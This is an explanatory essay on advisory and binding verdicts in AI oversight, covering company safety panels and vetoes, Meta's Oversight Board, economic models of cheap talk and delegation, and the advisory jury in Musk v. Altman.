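# Advisory and binding verdicts in the oversight of AI

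## What separates advice from a binding verdict

Many decisions about artificial intelligence involve two parties. A review body, such as a panel, jury, committee, board or auditor, studies the evidence and gives a verdict. A decision-maker, such as a judge, an agency or a chief executive, then acts on it. The verdict is advisory if the decision-maker may lawfully decline to follow it, and binding if it settles the matter unless a separate authority, such as a court, reverses it. Companies and governments have set up both kinds of body to oversee AI, but often you can't tell from the name which kind a body is. A "safety board" may have a veto, or it may only give advice.

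The words "advisory" and "binding" also cover a range of verdicts. Some advice can be ignored without consequence, and some is nearly as hard to disregard as an order.

### One panel, five arrangements

Suppose a company plans to release a new AI model to the public. A panel of seven experts reviews the test results, finds that users can too easily talk the model into helping with biological weapons, and votes five to two against release. The chief executive disagrees. Whether the company can release the model anyway depends on the panel's rules.

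Under the weakest rules, the company may ignore the panel, and the chief executive can release the model the same afternoon despite the panel's advice. This is an override, a decision that departs from an advisory verdict after the review body has given it. It carries no legal penalty. A panel member might resign in protest, and employees might object if they learn of the vote, but these rules let the company keep it secret. The panel cannot reverse the release, but the company's directors or a regulator with power over the product could, possibly without ever having seen the advice.

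Advice can come with a duty to give reasons, which requires the recipient to explain any departure from it, in public or to a court. The chief executive still acts next and has the last word, but must explain in writing why five of the seven experts were wrong about the weapons risk. That takes time and leaves a document that journalists, investors and, after an accident, lawyers can read. How hard it is to refuse the advice therefore depends on who reads the reasons. Writing two bland paragraphs that nobody checks takes almost no effort, but if a court may strike down a decision for poor reasons, a judge can send the release back.

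Part of the output of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is advisory. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), policy recommendations do not bind Meta, but the company must respond to them publicly within sixty days. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the Board has made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of them in whole or in part. Both authors sit on the Board, and the count is the Board's own. The count is also weak evidence of influence because it does not separate recommendations that changed what Meta did from any it would have carried out anyway.

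A company can bind itself more tightly with an override standard, the test that a decision-maker must meet before departing from advice. Such standards run from no test at all to a heavy presumption in the advice's favour. The chief executive might have to show that the panel misread the data, or produce results that the panel never saw. The test can also be a vote. *How to design an AI ethics board*, a 2023 paper on the choices open to companies, gives the example of a contract that lets the directors override the panel if they reach the same voting majority. The paper gives no worked figures, but if the panel decided against releasing a model by five votes of seven, about 71 percent, a board of nine directors would need seven votes to release it. The panel's verdict stands unless the chief executive can win those seven votes.

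The effect of the test then depends largely on who judges whether the company has met it. Anyone can count votes, but whether an error is "clear" or evidence is "new" is a matter of opinion, and if the company judges this itself, the standard becomes only a duty to give reasons. The voting rule also shows that a verdict can be binding on the chief executive but advisory for the company as a whole. The chief executive cannot get round the panel without going to a separate authority, the directors, while the company can lawfully decline the verdict by a vote of its own board.

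A one-way veto is the power to stop an action without the power to compel it. With a veto, the panel's five votes block the March release. The company can then strengthen the safeguards and return to the panel, shelve the model, or appeal to whatever authority stands above the panel. Releasing the model anyway would break a contract, a charter or a statute, and the penalty would depend on which. If the panel had voted in favour, the chief executive could still have held the model back. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent in the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could stop things but not run them.

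Vetoes differ in what happens if the panel does not respond. If the release goes ahead unless the panel objects within thirty days, a panel that is short of staff or information lets the model through. If the release needs the panel's approval, the same shortage delays the model, which gives the company a reason to want the panel properly staffed.

Finally, the panel might make the whole decision, including whether to release the model, on what date and with which safeguards. The chief executive would advise the panel, and the company's staff would carry out its decision. Refusing would be disobedience, and a chief executive who thought the panel was wrong would have to go to court or to whoever set the panel up.

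The Oversight Board's rulings on whether individual posts stay up or come down are binding. Meta must comply within seven days unless doing so could violate the law. Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 such decisions. Meta extends a ruling to identical posts only where it determines that it has the technical and operational capacity. Meta also still writes the general rules, and the Board can only advise on them. The Board sometimes gives both a binding ruling and advice in the same case.

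Even a binding verdict needs someone to enforce it. *How to design an AI ethics board* points out that a company and an outside panel can agree by contract that the panel's decisions are binding, but the panel still cannot force the company to follow them. The usual remedy for breaking a contract is compensation, and a company with a valuable model to sell may prefer to pay. A panel can therefore have the legal right to decide (formal authority) without actual control over what happens (real authority).

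### External, independent and binding

A panel can be independent and external without its verdict being binding, although the phrase "independent external panel" suggests a body that can stop something. A body is external if it sits outside the organisation whose decisions it reviews. It is independent if the decision-maker cannot punish its members, cut its funding or replace it for giving an unwelcome answer. Neither property determines whether the body's verdict is binding.

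A company's internal bodies can have the power to make binding decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' safety policies, cites the South Korean internet company Naver, whose board or risk management committee makes the final decisions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI also has a committee that can halt a release. An outside body may have no power to bind the company it advises. OpenAI once convened an advisory commission, whose members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, and the commission recommended that the company remain a nonprofit. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*, OpenAI was not obliged to adopt any of the commission's advice.

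Independence has several parts, and a body may have some without the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues take their test from NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. They call these technical, managerial and financial independence. For AI companies, Yoshino and Lemos list independence in decisions, in money and in the choice of members, and they include the power to make decisions that bind the company under the first. That power is reasonable to want, but it is a different property from independence. A university panel with secure funding can be entirely independent and have no power, while a committee of senior executives can have the final say on a release even though its members depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

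The Oversight Board is a mixed case. It is legally external to Meta, because Meta pays money into a trust and a company under that trust holds the members' contracts. But Meta chooses the trustees, who confirm the members. According to Meta's *Further asked questions*, Meta also picked the original co-chairs and chose the first members with them. However, the trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a ruling on content. Meta can rewrite the part of the bylaws that sets out its own duties, but it needs the consent of two-thirds of the members to take away an authority that the Board already has.

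The rules governing the Oversight Board protect individual members from reprisal quite well, but they do much less to protect the institution from a funder that loses interest. Meta cannot take back a grant it has made, but Just Security notes that Meta remains the trust's only contributor. Quartz (2026), drawing on reporting by Engadget, wrote in May that part of the Board's money for 2028 had yet to arrive while talks about its future continued. The Board had also sought to work with AI companies, and Meta had not moved that forward.

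An oversight body can lack independence or lack power, and the remedies differ. A body whose members depend on the company for their careers may never use its veto, and more legal power will not help. A body that speaks freely but changes nothing already has independence and needs more power.

### What an AI company decides

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. The decisions that a review body could examine fall roughly under training, internal use, release and safeguards. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers similar decisions, and is part of a voluntary code that companies can use to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to putting safety and security measures in place, and to deciding whether to proceed with a model's development, market release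 and use based on whether they find the risks acceptable.

Training comes first and is awkward to review. A panel that meets before a training run must judge a model that does not yet exist, so it has to rely on forecasts and on tests of earlier models.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment, or internal use, as making a model available only within the company. Employees can use such models to write code, do AI research and generate training data for later models, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls for companies to report these uses. The internal versions often have fewer safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers design to comply with any request, and internal systems that can execute code and launch training runs.

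Most legal duties nevertheless apply only when a company releases a model to outsiders. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, is a partial exception. Before a company releases a frontier model publicly or uses it extensively in-house, it must set out its risk assessments and mitigations, and why it thinks them adequate (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law requires this explanation but leaves the decision with the company. In the invented case, a panel that could veto only the release would have no say over the months in which the company's own engineers were already using the model.

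The decision people usually have in mind is release, which is rarely a plain yes or no. A company can open a model to a few customers first, or keep it on its own servers, where it can still cut off access. Verdicts therefore tend to include safeguards as conditions, such as allowing release only once the model reliably refuses a certain class of request, or once the company better protects the model against theft. A company may accept a condition and then argue that it has complied, so a panel that can impose conditions also needs the right to check whether they have been met.

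Management now makes most of these choices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that a board-level risk committee provided oversight at only three of the twelve companies, and that in most cases chief executives kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. The European code asks signatories to describe whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, influences the decision to proceed, but a company could comply by answering that it has no influence.

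### Why courts and medicine are relevant

The record for AI is short, and much of it is private. Stokel-Walker asked who at Anthropic has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, and found no clear answer in the prospectus for the company's November 2026 stock market listing. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit mandate that the decision go to the board. Outsiders know even less about internal use, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". There are few public cases in which a review body told an AI company no, so it is hard to tell whether a given veto works in practice.

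Older institutions have longer records of advisory and binding verdicts than AI oversight does. A jury's verdict is binding in some American trials and only advisory in others. Scientific committees vote on new medicines for the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes the decision itself. Research review boards can refuse a study on human subjects, and auditors can refuse to give a company's accounts a clean opinion. These bodies are comparable to the safety committees of AI companies and to government panels on AI because each arrangement has a group that has studied the evidence, a decision-maker under pressures of its own, and a rule for what happens when the two disagree. A drug committee also votes on one product after another under much the same rules, so where both the vote and the final decision are public, researchers can count how often they differ and look for explanations.

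Comparisons between AI oversight and older institutions have limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms for saying no, from the referee to the product recall, as illustrations rather than a representative sample. They concede that people built all of them for things slower than frontier AI, within one country, and for risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. Evidence from courts and medicine should therefore apply best to how people treat advice they dislike, and least well to the consequences of a mistake. Judges, regulators and chief executives can all resent a panel's advice. But a regulator that wrongly overrules its scientists can later withdraw the drug, whereas once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies.

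## Why a decision-maker follows advice it could ignore

A chief executive who can overrule a safety panel may rarely do so, because the panel knows more. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this with a model in which a decision-maker must choose among several projects that look alike at first, some of which would do real damage. An adviser investigates and proposes one. The decision-maker can investigate too, but that takes time and effort. If it learns what the projects are worth, it picks the one it prefers, whatever the adviser proposed. If it learns nothing, it approves the adviser's proposal, because any other choice would be a guess.

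The decision-maker always has formal authority, but the adviser has real authority whenever it is informed and the decision-maker is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adviser learns what it needs in 90 percent of cases and the decision-maker, independently, in 20 percent. The adviser then decides 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, of cases without any legal power. This holds only while their interests are reasonably close, because if the adviser might propose something ruinous, doing nothing could be better than approving blindly.

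A decision-maker with too many projects to supervise or a short deadline checks each project less and approves more. But real authority goes to whoever brings the informed proposal. At an AI company, that may be the staff who built the model and want to release it, in which case a short deadline increases their influence rather than the safety panel's.

Frequently overruling an adviser also leads it to investigate less over time, because part of its reason to investigate is that it expects its proposals to prevail. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient decision-maker may let small disagreements go and build a reputation for overruling only on important matters.

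A chief executive may follow a panel's advice even when the two clearly differ in how much risk they accept. Suppose a model's chance of causing some specified harm could be anything from 0 to 10 percent, with every value equally likely, and only the panel learns the figure. The panel wants to hold the model back if the risk is above 4 percent, and the chief executive wants to hold it back if the risk is above 5 percent. If the panel recommends holding back, the risk is between 4 and 10 percent and averages 7 percent. If the panel recommends release, the risk averages 2 percent. The chief executive agrees with the panel in both cases, because the first average is above 5 percent and the second is below it. A chief executive who saw the figure would overrule the panel in one case in ten, when the risk is between 4 and 5 percent, but one who can't see it does best by following the panel every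 time.

That example works because the choice is yes or no. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) contrasts such choices with choices of degree, where any difference in preferences makes the decision-maker willing to depart at least slightly from the recommendation.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

Many verdicts on AI are about degree, such as how long to delay a release or how strict safeguards should be. The standard model of such advice is in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

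Suppose the right level of safeguards is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The panel learns the number and the chief executive does not. The chief executive wants to match it, and loses the square of the difference between the chosen level and the right one. The panel is more cautious and always wants b more, so if the right level is 0.6 and b is 0.1, it wants 0.7. The panel sends a message, which carries no penalty and which nobody can check, and the chief executive then chooses the level. Economists call this cheap talk.

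The panel cannot credibly report the exact number. If the chief executive took reports at face value, a panel that had seen 0.6 would report 0.7. If the chief executive expected this and subtracted 0.1, the panel would add another 0.1, and the exaggeration would keep growing. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the panel in effect reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in.

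Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, derives the ranges. With two messages, "low" and "high", the chief executive responds to each by picking the midpoint of its range. The boundary between the ranges must fall where the panel likes both responses equally, because otherwise a panel near the boundary would gain by sending the other message. If the boundary is a, the responses are a/2 and (1 + a)/2. The panel's ideal level at the boundary, a + b, must lie halfway between them, so a = 1/2 − 2b. With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the chief executive chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A panel that has seen exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each choice.

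By the same reasoning, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, which limits how many will fit. At b = 0.1, three ranges would have lengths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small x is, so at most two messages are possible. In general, N messages fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Once b reaches 1/4, only one message is possible, so the advice conveys no information.

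With N messages, the chief executive's expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The chief executive would expect to lose 1/(12N²) if the N ranges were equal, and expects to lose a further b²(N² − 1)/3 because they are not. With b = 0.1 and two messages, the total is 0.021 + 0.010, or about 0.031. With no advice, the chief executive would choose 0.5 and expect to lose 1/12, or about 0.083, so two crude messages from a biased panel reduce the expected loss by nearly two-thirds.

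The longest range is always at the top. A panel with a reputation for caution is therefore fairly precise when it reports that a model needs few safeguards, and vague when it reports that a model needs many. Jiang describes a related result by Morgan and Stocken, that when some share analysts have reasons to mislead investors, analysts' bad news can be credible when their good news is not. The reverse is true of a cautious safety panel, which is most believable when it clears a model.

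Even this much communication is not guaranteed, because every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which messages mean nothing (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT). If the chief executive ignores the panel, the panel has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the chief executive is then right to ignore them. Neither side can fix this alone. A panel that wants the same outcome in every case, such as blocking every model whatever the tests show, also conveys nothing.

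### When handing over the decision is better

If the panel decides instead, it picks its own ideal level, which always differs from the chief executive's by b, so the chief executive's loss is b². *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) sets this out for the same model. At b = 0.1 the loss is 0.010, a third of the loss with advice. The table repeats the calculation for other values of b.

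| Difference in preferences (b) | Most messages possible | Expected loss with the best advice | Loss if the panel decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a decision-maker does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to its own uncertainty. In this example, if two or more messages are possible, N² − 1 is at least 3, so the extra loss from unequal ranges alone is at least b², which is the entire loss from handing over. Handing over remains better until b² exceeds 1/12, at about b = 0.289. When b is between 0.25 and 0.289, the chief executive would be right to ignore everything the panel said as an adviser,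 but would still do better to let it decide.

Whether the chief executive gains from handing the decision to the panel depends as much on how uncertain they are as on how far they disagree with it. If they already knew that the right level lay within a range only 0.2 wide, choosing the middle would give a loss of about 0.003, well below the 0.010 from letting the panel decide at b = 0.1. A company therefore gains most from a binding panel where it knows least. These figures measure the chief executive's losses, and outsiders' losses may differ. A public that shared the panel's caution would lose nothing if the panel decided, and about 0.041 if the panel only advised.

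A company can also hand over part of a decision. Krishna and Morgan found that a decision-maker who can commit to limits in advance should never hand over everything. In the running example, letting the panel choose any level up to 0.9 cuts the loss from 0.010 to about 0.0087, because the ceiling stops the panel from overshooting when the right level is high. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reports that, in the same model, committing to an arbitrator who hears the adviser and then decides also beats relying on advice.

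Economists disagree about whether a decision-maker should keep a veto after delegating a decision. Dessein found that keeping one usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest between the two parties is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, built a model in which full delegation loses its advantage over a veto. Both studies concern a veto kept by the party that delegated the decision, which is different from a safety panel's veto over a company.

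A decision-maker has less reason to hand over the decision if the adviser chooses what to investigate. In the model of Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert with the power to decide learns only what it needs for its own preferred action. An expert who must persuade knows that the decision-maker will discount self-serving findings. In some settings it therefore gathers information that is equally useful to both, and advice then works better than delegation.

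Dessein's result also assumes that everyone knows how much the two sides' interests differ. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, ran a laboratory experiment without that assumption. Only the "worker" knew which of four situations held. In three, the worker and manager wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, the worker's favourite paid the reverse, and a compromise paid each 80. Managers could keep the decision and listen to the worker, or hand it over with some projects ruled out.

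Managers often kept the decision. Workers nearly always told the truth when their interests matched the managers' and misled them mainly when those interests clashed, so their messages carried more information than simpler theories predicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a modest number of trusting managers may be enough to produce this, since their trust gives even calculating workers a reason to keep honest messages meaningful. The arithmetic above may therefore understate what advice is worth between real people.

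### When the company holds the evidence

In all these models, the adviser knows more than the decision-maker. In AI, the company under review usually knows more than the panel advising it, because the company trains the AI model, runs many of the tests and decides what the panel sees. Information is then filtered twice, first when staff choose what to show the panel and again when the panel chooses what to tell the chief executive.

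An intermediary can sometimes improve the advice a decision-maker receives. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a junior official who reports to a minister through a senior official with the opposite bias. By making the junior's reports less precise, the senior can reduce the junior's temptation to distort them, and the minister can end up better informed than by asking the junior directly. A cautious panel between eager engineers and a chief executive has roughly this structure. But the benefit depends on how far the parties disagree, and a real company may not have the right amount of disagreement.

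The larger problem is that, by Aghion and Tirole's argument, a chief executive who has the test results now has real as well as formal authority, and can do without the panel's recommendation. Giving the panel a veto does not fix this by itself. *Transferable control* makes the general point that formal control rights are useless if their holder lacks the information needed to use them. A panel that has a veto but sees only the company's summary is in the position of the overloaded boss, and will tend to approve what the company proposes.

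The company's private knowledge can also make the advice less informative. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) finds that this can happen in a model where the decision-maker has its own imperfect evidence.

A serious argument for keeping verdicts advisory is that a company may withhold information from a panel that can overrule it. Aghion and Tirole found that if interests differ sharply, an informed party shares less with a superior who has the right to decide, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule it. A company facing a panel with a veto is in that position, but it risks less by opening its files to a panel that can only advise. The argument is much weaker if the panel can demand raw results or run its own tests. Cheap talk is a model of claims that nobody can check, whereas with checkable evidence the company can stay silent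 but cannot easily lie, and the panel can draw conclusions from the silence.

### The cost of being seen to override

A decision-maker may also follow advice it believes is wrong, because it fears what will happen if people find out that it did not. A simple inequality shows how this works. It is an illustration, not a published result. The decision-maker follows the advice when

gain from ignoring it < chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

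Suppose ignoring the panel is worth $10 million to the company, and exposure would cost it $40 million in lost customers, staff and goodwill. The company follows the advice only if the chance of exposure is above one in four. If the vote is secret and the chance is one in ten, the expected cost is $4 million and the company overrides the panel. If the panel can publish its own verdict, the expected cost is close to $40 million and the company follows the advice.

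The gain in the inequality is the benefit that the decision-maker, after hearing the advice, believes it would get from ignoring it. A persuasive report therefore reduces the gain.

If the harm from exposure is fixed, fear of exposure protects advice best when the stakes are lowest. A release worth 100 would go ahead even if exposure were certain. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar pattern for a decision-maker who can stop a project already under way only at a large loss, and so steps in only if the project is bad enough to justify it. The harm from exposure probably rises with the stakes, since a disaster after an ignored warning damages a company far more than a minor fault would, but it need not rise as fast as the gain. Fear of exposure also protects bad advice as much as good advice, so a chief executive might hold back a safe model just to avoid blame.

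Non-binding shareholder votes offer a way to distinguish the effect of this pressure from the effect of information. Shareholders vote on executive pay, for example, and directors can often legally ignore the result. Directors might learn something from a heavy vote against a pay package, or they might only fear for their seats, because shareholders have formal authority over who sits on the board.

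The cheap-talk model implies that directors can learn from the count only if shareholders vote differently depending on what they know. If the same 40 percent oppose every package, directors learn nothing when 40 percent oppose the next one. Directors will also discount even a surprising result if they believe that shareholders want something quite different from what is good for the company. One could test whether directors learn from the votes by comparing those who received similarly unexpected votes but faced different risks of losing their seats. If the votes carry information, the secure directors should respond too, but if only the directors at risk respond, the votes work mainly as a threat.

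### What an agreement rate can show

The easiest thing to count is how often the final decision matches the advice. Researchers have calculated this rate for the FDA and its committees, and a company could publish one for its safety panel. But as with the Oversight Board's recommendations to Meta, a high rate need not mean that the advice mattered.

Some agreement happens by chance. If a panel approves 90 percent of models at random, and a chief executive who never reads its reports also releases 90 percent, they will both favour release in 81 percent of cases and both oppose it in 1 percent, so they will agree 82 percent of the time. An agreement rate means little until one subtracts the agreement that the two parties' approval rates alone would produce by chance.

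Apart from chance, a decision may match the panel's advice for four reasons. The panel may have changed the decision-maker's mind, which is influence. The two may already have agreed, perhaps because the chief executive picked like-minded members. The cases may have been so easy that any competent person would have reached the same answer. Or the panel may have adjusted its advice to what it expected the chief executive to accept. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate, but warn that subordinates tend not to make proposals they know will fail. In the example with the 4 and 5 percent thresholds, the panel gets its way every time. A panel that recommended release whenever it thought the chief executive wanted to release would have the same record without any influence.

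Different evidence would separate these explanations. If the chief executive writes down an intended decision before seeing the advice, later changes point to influence, and a match from the start points to shared views or an easy case. Outside experts who do not know the outcome can judge how obvious each case was. Suppose they judge 80 of 100 cases obvious, and the decision matched the advice in all 80 but in only 10 of the other 20. The overall agreement rate is 90 percent, but in the cases where advice could have made a difference it is 50 percent, no better than chance. The panel's own papers can show trimming, for example if members' private votes before a meeting are regularly harsher than the panel's verdict.

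Close votes provide a stronger test. Cases that a panel of seven rejects by four to three should be much like those it approves by four to three, so if the final decisions differ sharply between the two groups, the verdict itself is probably influencing them. This test needs dozens of close votes. A drug regulator may accumulate that many over the years, but an AI company with a few major releases a year will not. For organisations with so few cases, Aghion and Tirole mention questionnaires, a look at whom the decisions benefit, and a cruder sign, whom people in the organisation try to win over. For example, product managers who seek out the panel's members months before a launch presumably expect the verdict to matter.

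## Advisory juries and the judges who may overrule them

In most American civil trials with a jury, the judge must accept the jury's findings of fact. The Seventh Amendment to the Constitution guarantees a jury in federal suits of the kind that English common-law courts once heard, mainly claims for money. It does not cover claims that belonged to the separate courts of equity, such as those over the misuse of a trust. A judge decides those claims, but may ask a jury for advice.

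Rule 39 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives judges two ways to use a jury when the parties have no right to one. Under part (c)(1), the judge may try any issue with an advisory jury, without the parties' consent. Under part (c)(2), if the parties consent, the judge may hold a trial in which the jury's verdict has the same effect as if they had been entitled to a jury. The second option is unavailable in suits against the United States where a statute calls for a trial without a jury. The committee that drafted the rule in 1937 listed eleven states whose courts could already send questions of fact to a jury at their discretion.

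Jurors hear the witnesses, take instructions from the judge and fill in a verdict form whether their verdict is binding or advisory. A judge can discard a binding verdict only on narrow grounds, chiefly that no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence. No standard limits when a judge may reject an advisory verdict, because Rule 52(a) makes the judge responsible for finding the facts and stating the legal conclusions, just as if no jury had sat. The judge may do this aloud in court instead of in a written opinion.

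A federal judge with an advisory jury must give reasons for the decision, in the form of findings, whether or not the judge agrees with the jury. In many other advisory arrangements, decision-makers have to explain themselves only when they reject the advice, so following it saves them work.

An appeals court reviews the judge's findings, not the jury's. It upholds findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, and it considers questions of law afresh. A judge who rejects a unanimous advisory jury's verdict gets the same deference as one who adopts it.

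Trials with advisory juries and trials with binding ones look alike while they are under way, so people can disagree afterwards about which kind they had. In *Thomas v. Broward County Sheriff's Office*, a 2023 case in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, a jury had found that the sheriff's office discriminated and retaliated against a helicopter pilot, Scott Thomas, in violation of a law that protects the jobs of people who serve in the armed forces. Chief Judge William Pryor framed the question on appeal as whether Rule 39(c)(2) required a trial judge to accept a jury's finding on an issue the judge had instructed it to decide.

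Under that part of the rule, a verdict binds only if the parties consented, so a dispute over whether it is binding depends on what the lawyers and the judge said and did before anyone knew the result. After the verdict, each side has good reason to claim whichever status, binding or advisory, favors it. A company that asks a safety panel to "decide" something, without writing down whether the company may reject the panel's decision, risks the same argument.

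### The advisory jury in Musk v. Altman

In the spring of 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, used an advisory jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by building a for-profit business out of the nonprofit and of unjustly enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026), a win for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay OpenAI's nonprofit foundation up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled.

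One of OpenAI's defences was that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, and Musk filed in August 2024. OpenAI argued that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial. Both times she held that the parties disagreed about the facts and left the matter to the jury.

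In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) provided for nine jurors with no alternates and gave them the question of whether Musk had sued in time. It did not specify whether the judge would have to accept their answer. *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026) reported that on April 16 Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to Judge Gonzalez Rogers's proposal to separate liability from remedies and to have the jury serve in an advisory role on liability. The judge did not need their consent for an advisory jury, but having it on record made it much harder for the winner to claim later that the verdict had been binding.

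The judge also chose the questions the jury advised on and controlled what the jurors heard. She repeatedly stopped the parties from presenting evidence about AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Her reason was that the case concerned an alleged breach of trust.

After three weeks of trial, the jurors began deliberating at 8:30 on the morning of May 18. While they deliberated, Judge Gonzalez Rogers began hearing testimony on remedies. Musk's damages expert, who had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk handed the judge a note at 10:23. The jury had unanimously found that Musk filed both claims too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*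 (2026) reproduced the verdict form, on which the jurors had answered only the questions about timing and had not reached the question of whether anyone had breached a trust.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims from the bench that morning, including the one against Microsoft, and said a brief written ruling would follow. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict." Musk complained that the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, thought the finding was substantive because he believed Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor.

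### What a promise to follow advice is worth

If a judge promises in advance to accept an advisory verdict, the promise might make it binding in practice without any change in the law. It is not entirely clear how firm the promise was in *Musk v. Altman*. Shortly before the jury deliberated, Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow the verdict but had said she was likely to. That would have left her free to reject it, but by her own account after the verdict, she had committed to accepting it.

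Neither version of the promise had any legal effect. The judge could have withdrawn it at any time before judgment, and Rule 52(a) still required her to find the facts herself. A judge who kept such a promise against her own reading of the evidence would be neglecting that duty. A promise that respects the rule therefore needs a condition, such as "I will accept the verdict if the evidence reasonably supports it."

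With that exception, the promise is close to the ordinary test for a binding verdict, which a judge can also discard if no reasonable jury could have reached it. The judge's remark about "a substantial amount of evidence" resembles that test too. Appeals courts ask whether substantial evidence supports a jury's finding, whereas a judge who must find the facts asks which side's account is more likely to be true. She made the remark within minutes of the verdict, so it shouldn't be given too much weight. But if she did treat the jury's finding this way, the nine jurors had nearly as much authority in practice as a binding jury.

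The remaining difference is that a party who wins a binding verdict can appeal if the judge throws it out. The winner of an advisory verdict can only argue that the judge's own findings are wrong, even if the judge promised to follow the verdict. Breaking a public promise would embarrass a judge, but a federal judge has life tenure and can keep the job.

We can't tell from *Musk v. Altman* whether the promise affected the outcome, because the judge and the jury never visibly disagreed. She had watched the same three weeks of testimony as the jurors and may have reached the same conclusion before they began deliberating. Her earlier refusals to dismiss the case show only that she thought the timing was open to dispute. The promise would have been tested if the jury had found for Musk and she had thought the claims were late.

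The promise also gave up fairly little, because the jury advised only on liability and Gonzalez Rogers kept the decision on remedies for herself. If Musk had won the first phase, she would still have decided alone whether OpenAI should pay anything, whether Altman should keep his job and whether the company should be broken up. Giving up a decision is easier when a larger one comes after it. A chief executive could do something similar by promising to accept a panel's finding on whether a model can help build a weapon, while keeping the decision about what to do with the model.

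Still, a limited promise like this may be useful. The jurors answered a question about the past after hearing all the evidence on it, and the judge kept the questions that required her to design and supervise a remedy. The parties also knew the arrangement before the trial and could prepare for it. If the judge had announced only after the verdict that she would treat it as final, nobody could have known whether she would have done the same if the other side had won.

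### Whether the jury made an appeal harder

Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) suggests that the advisory jury could be crucial to any appeal. The claim is plausible, since the nine jurors and the judge had all rejected Musk's case. But Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. She thought the advantage of using a jury was that it supported the outcome's legitimacy.

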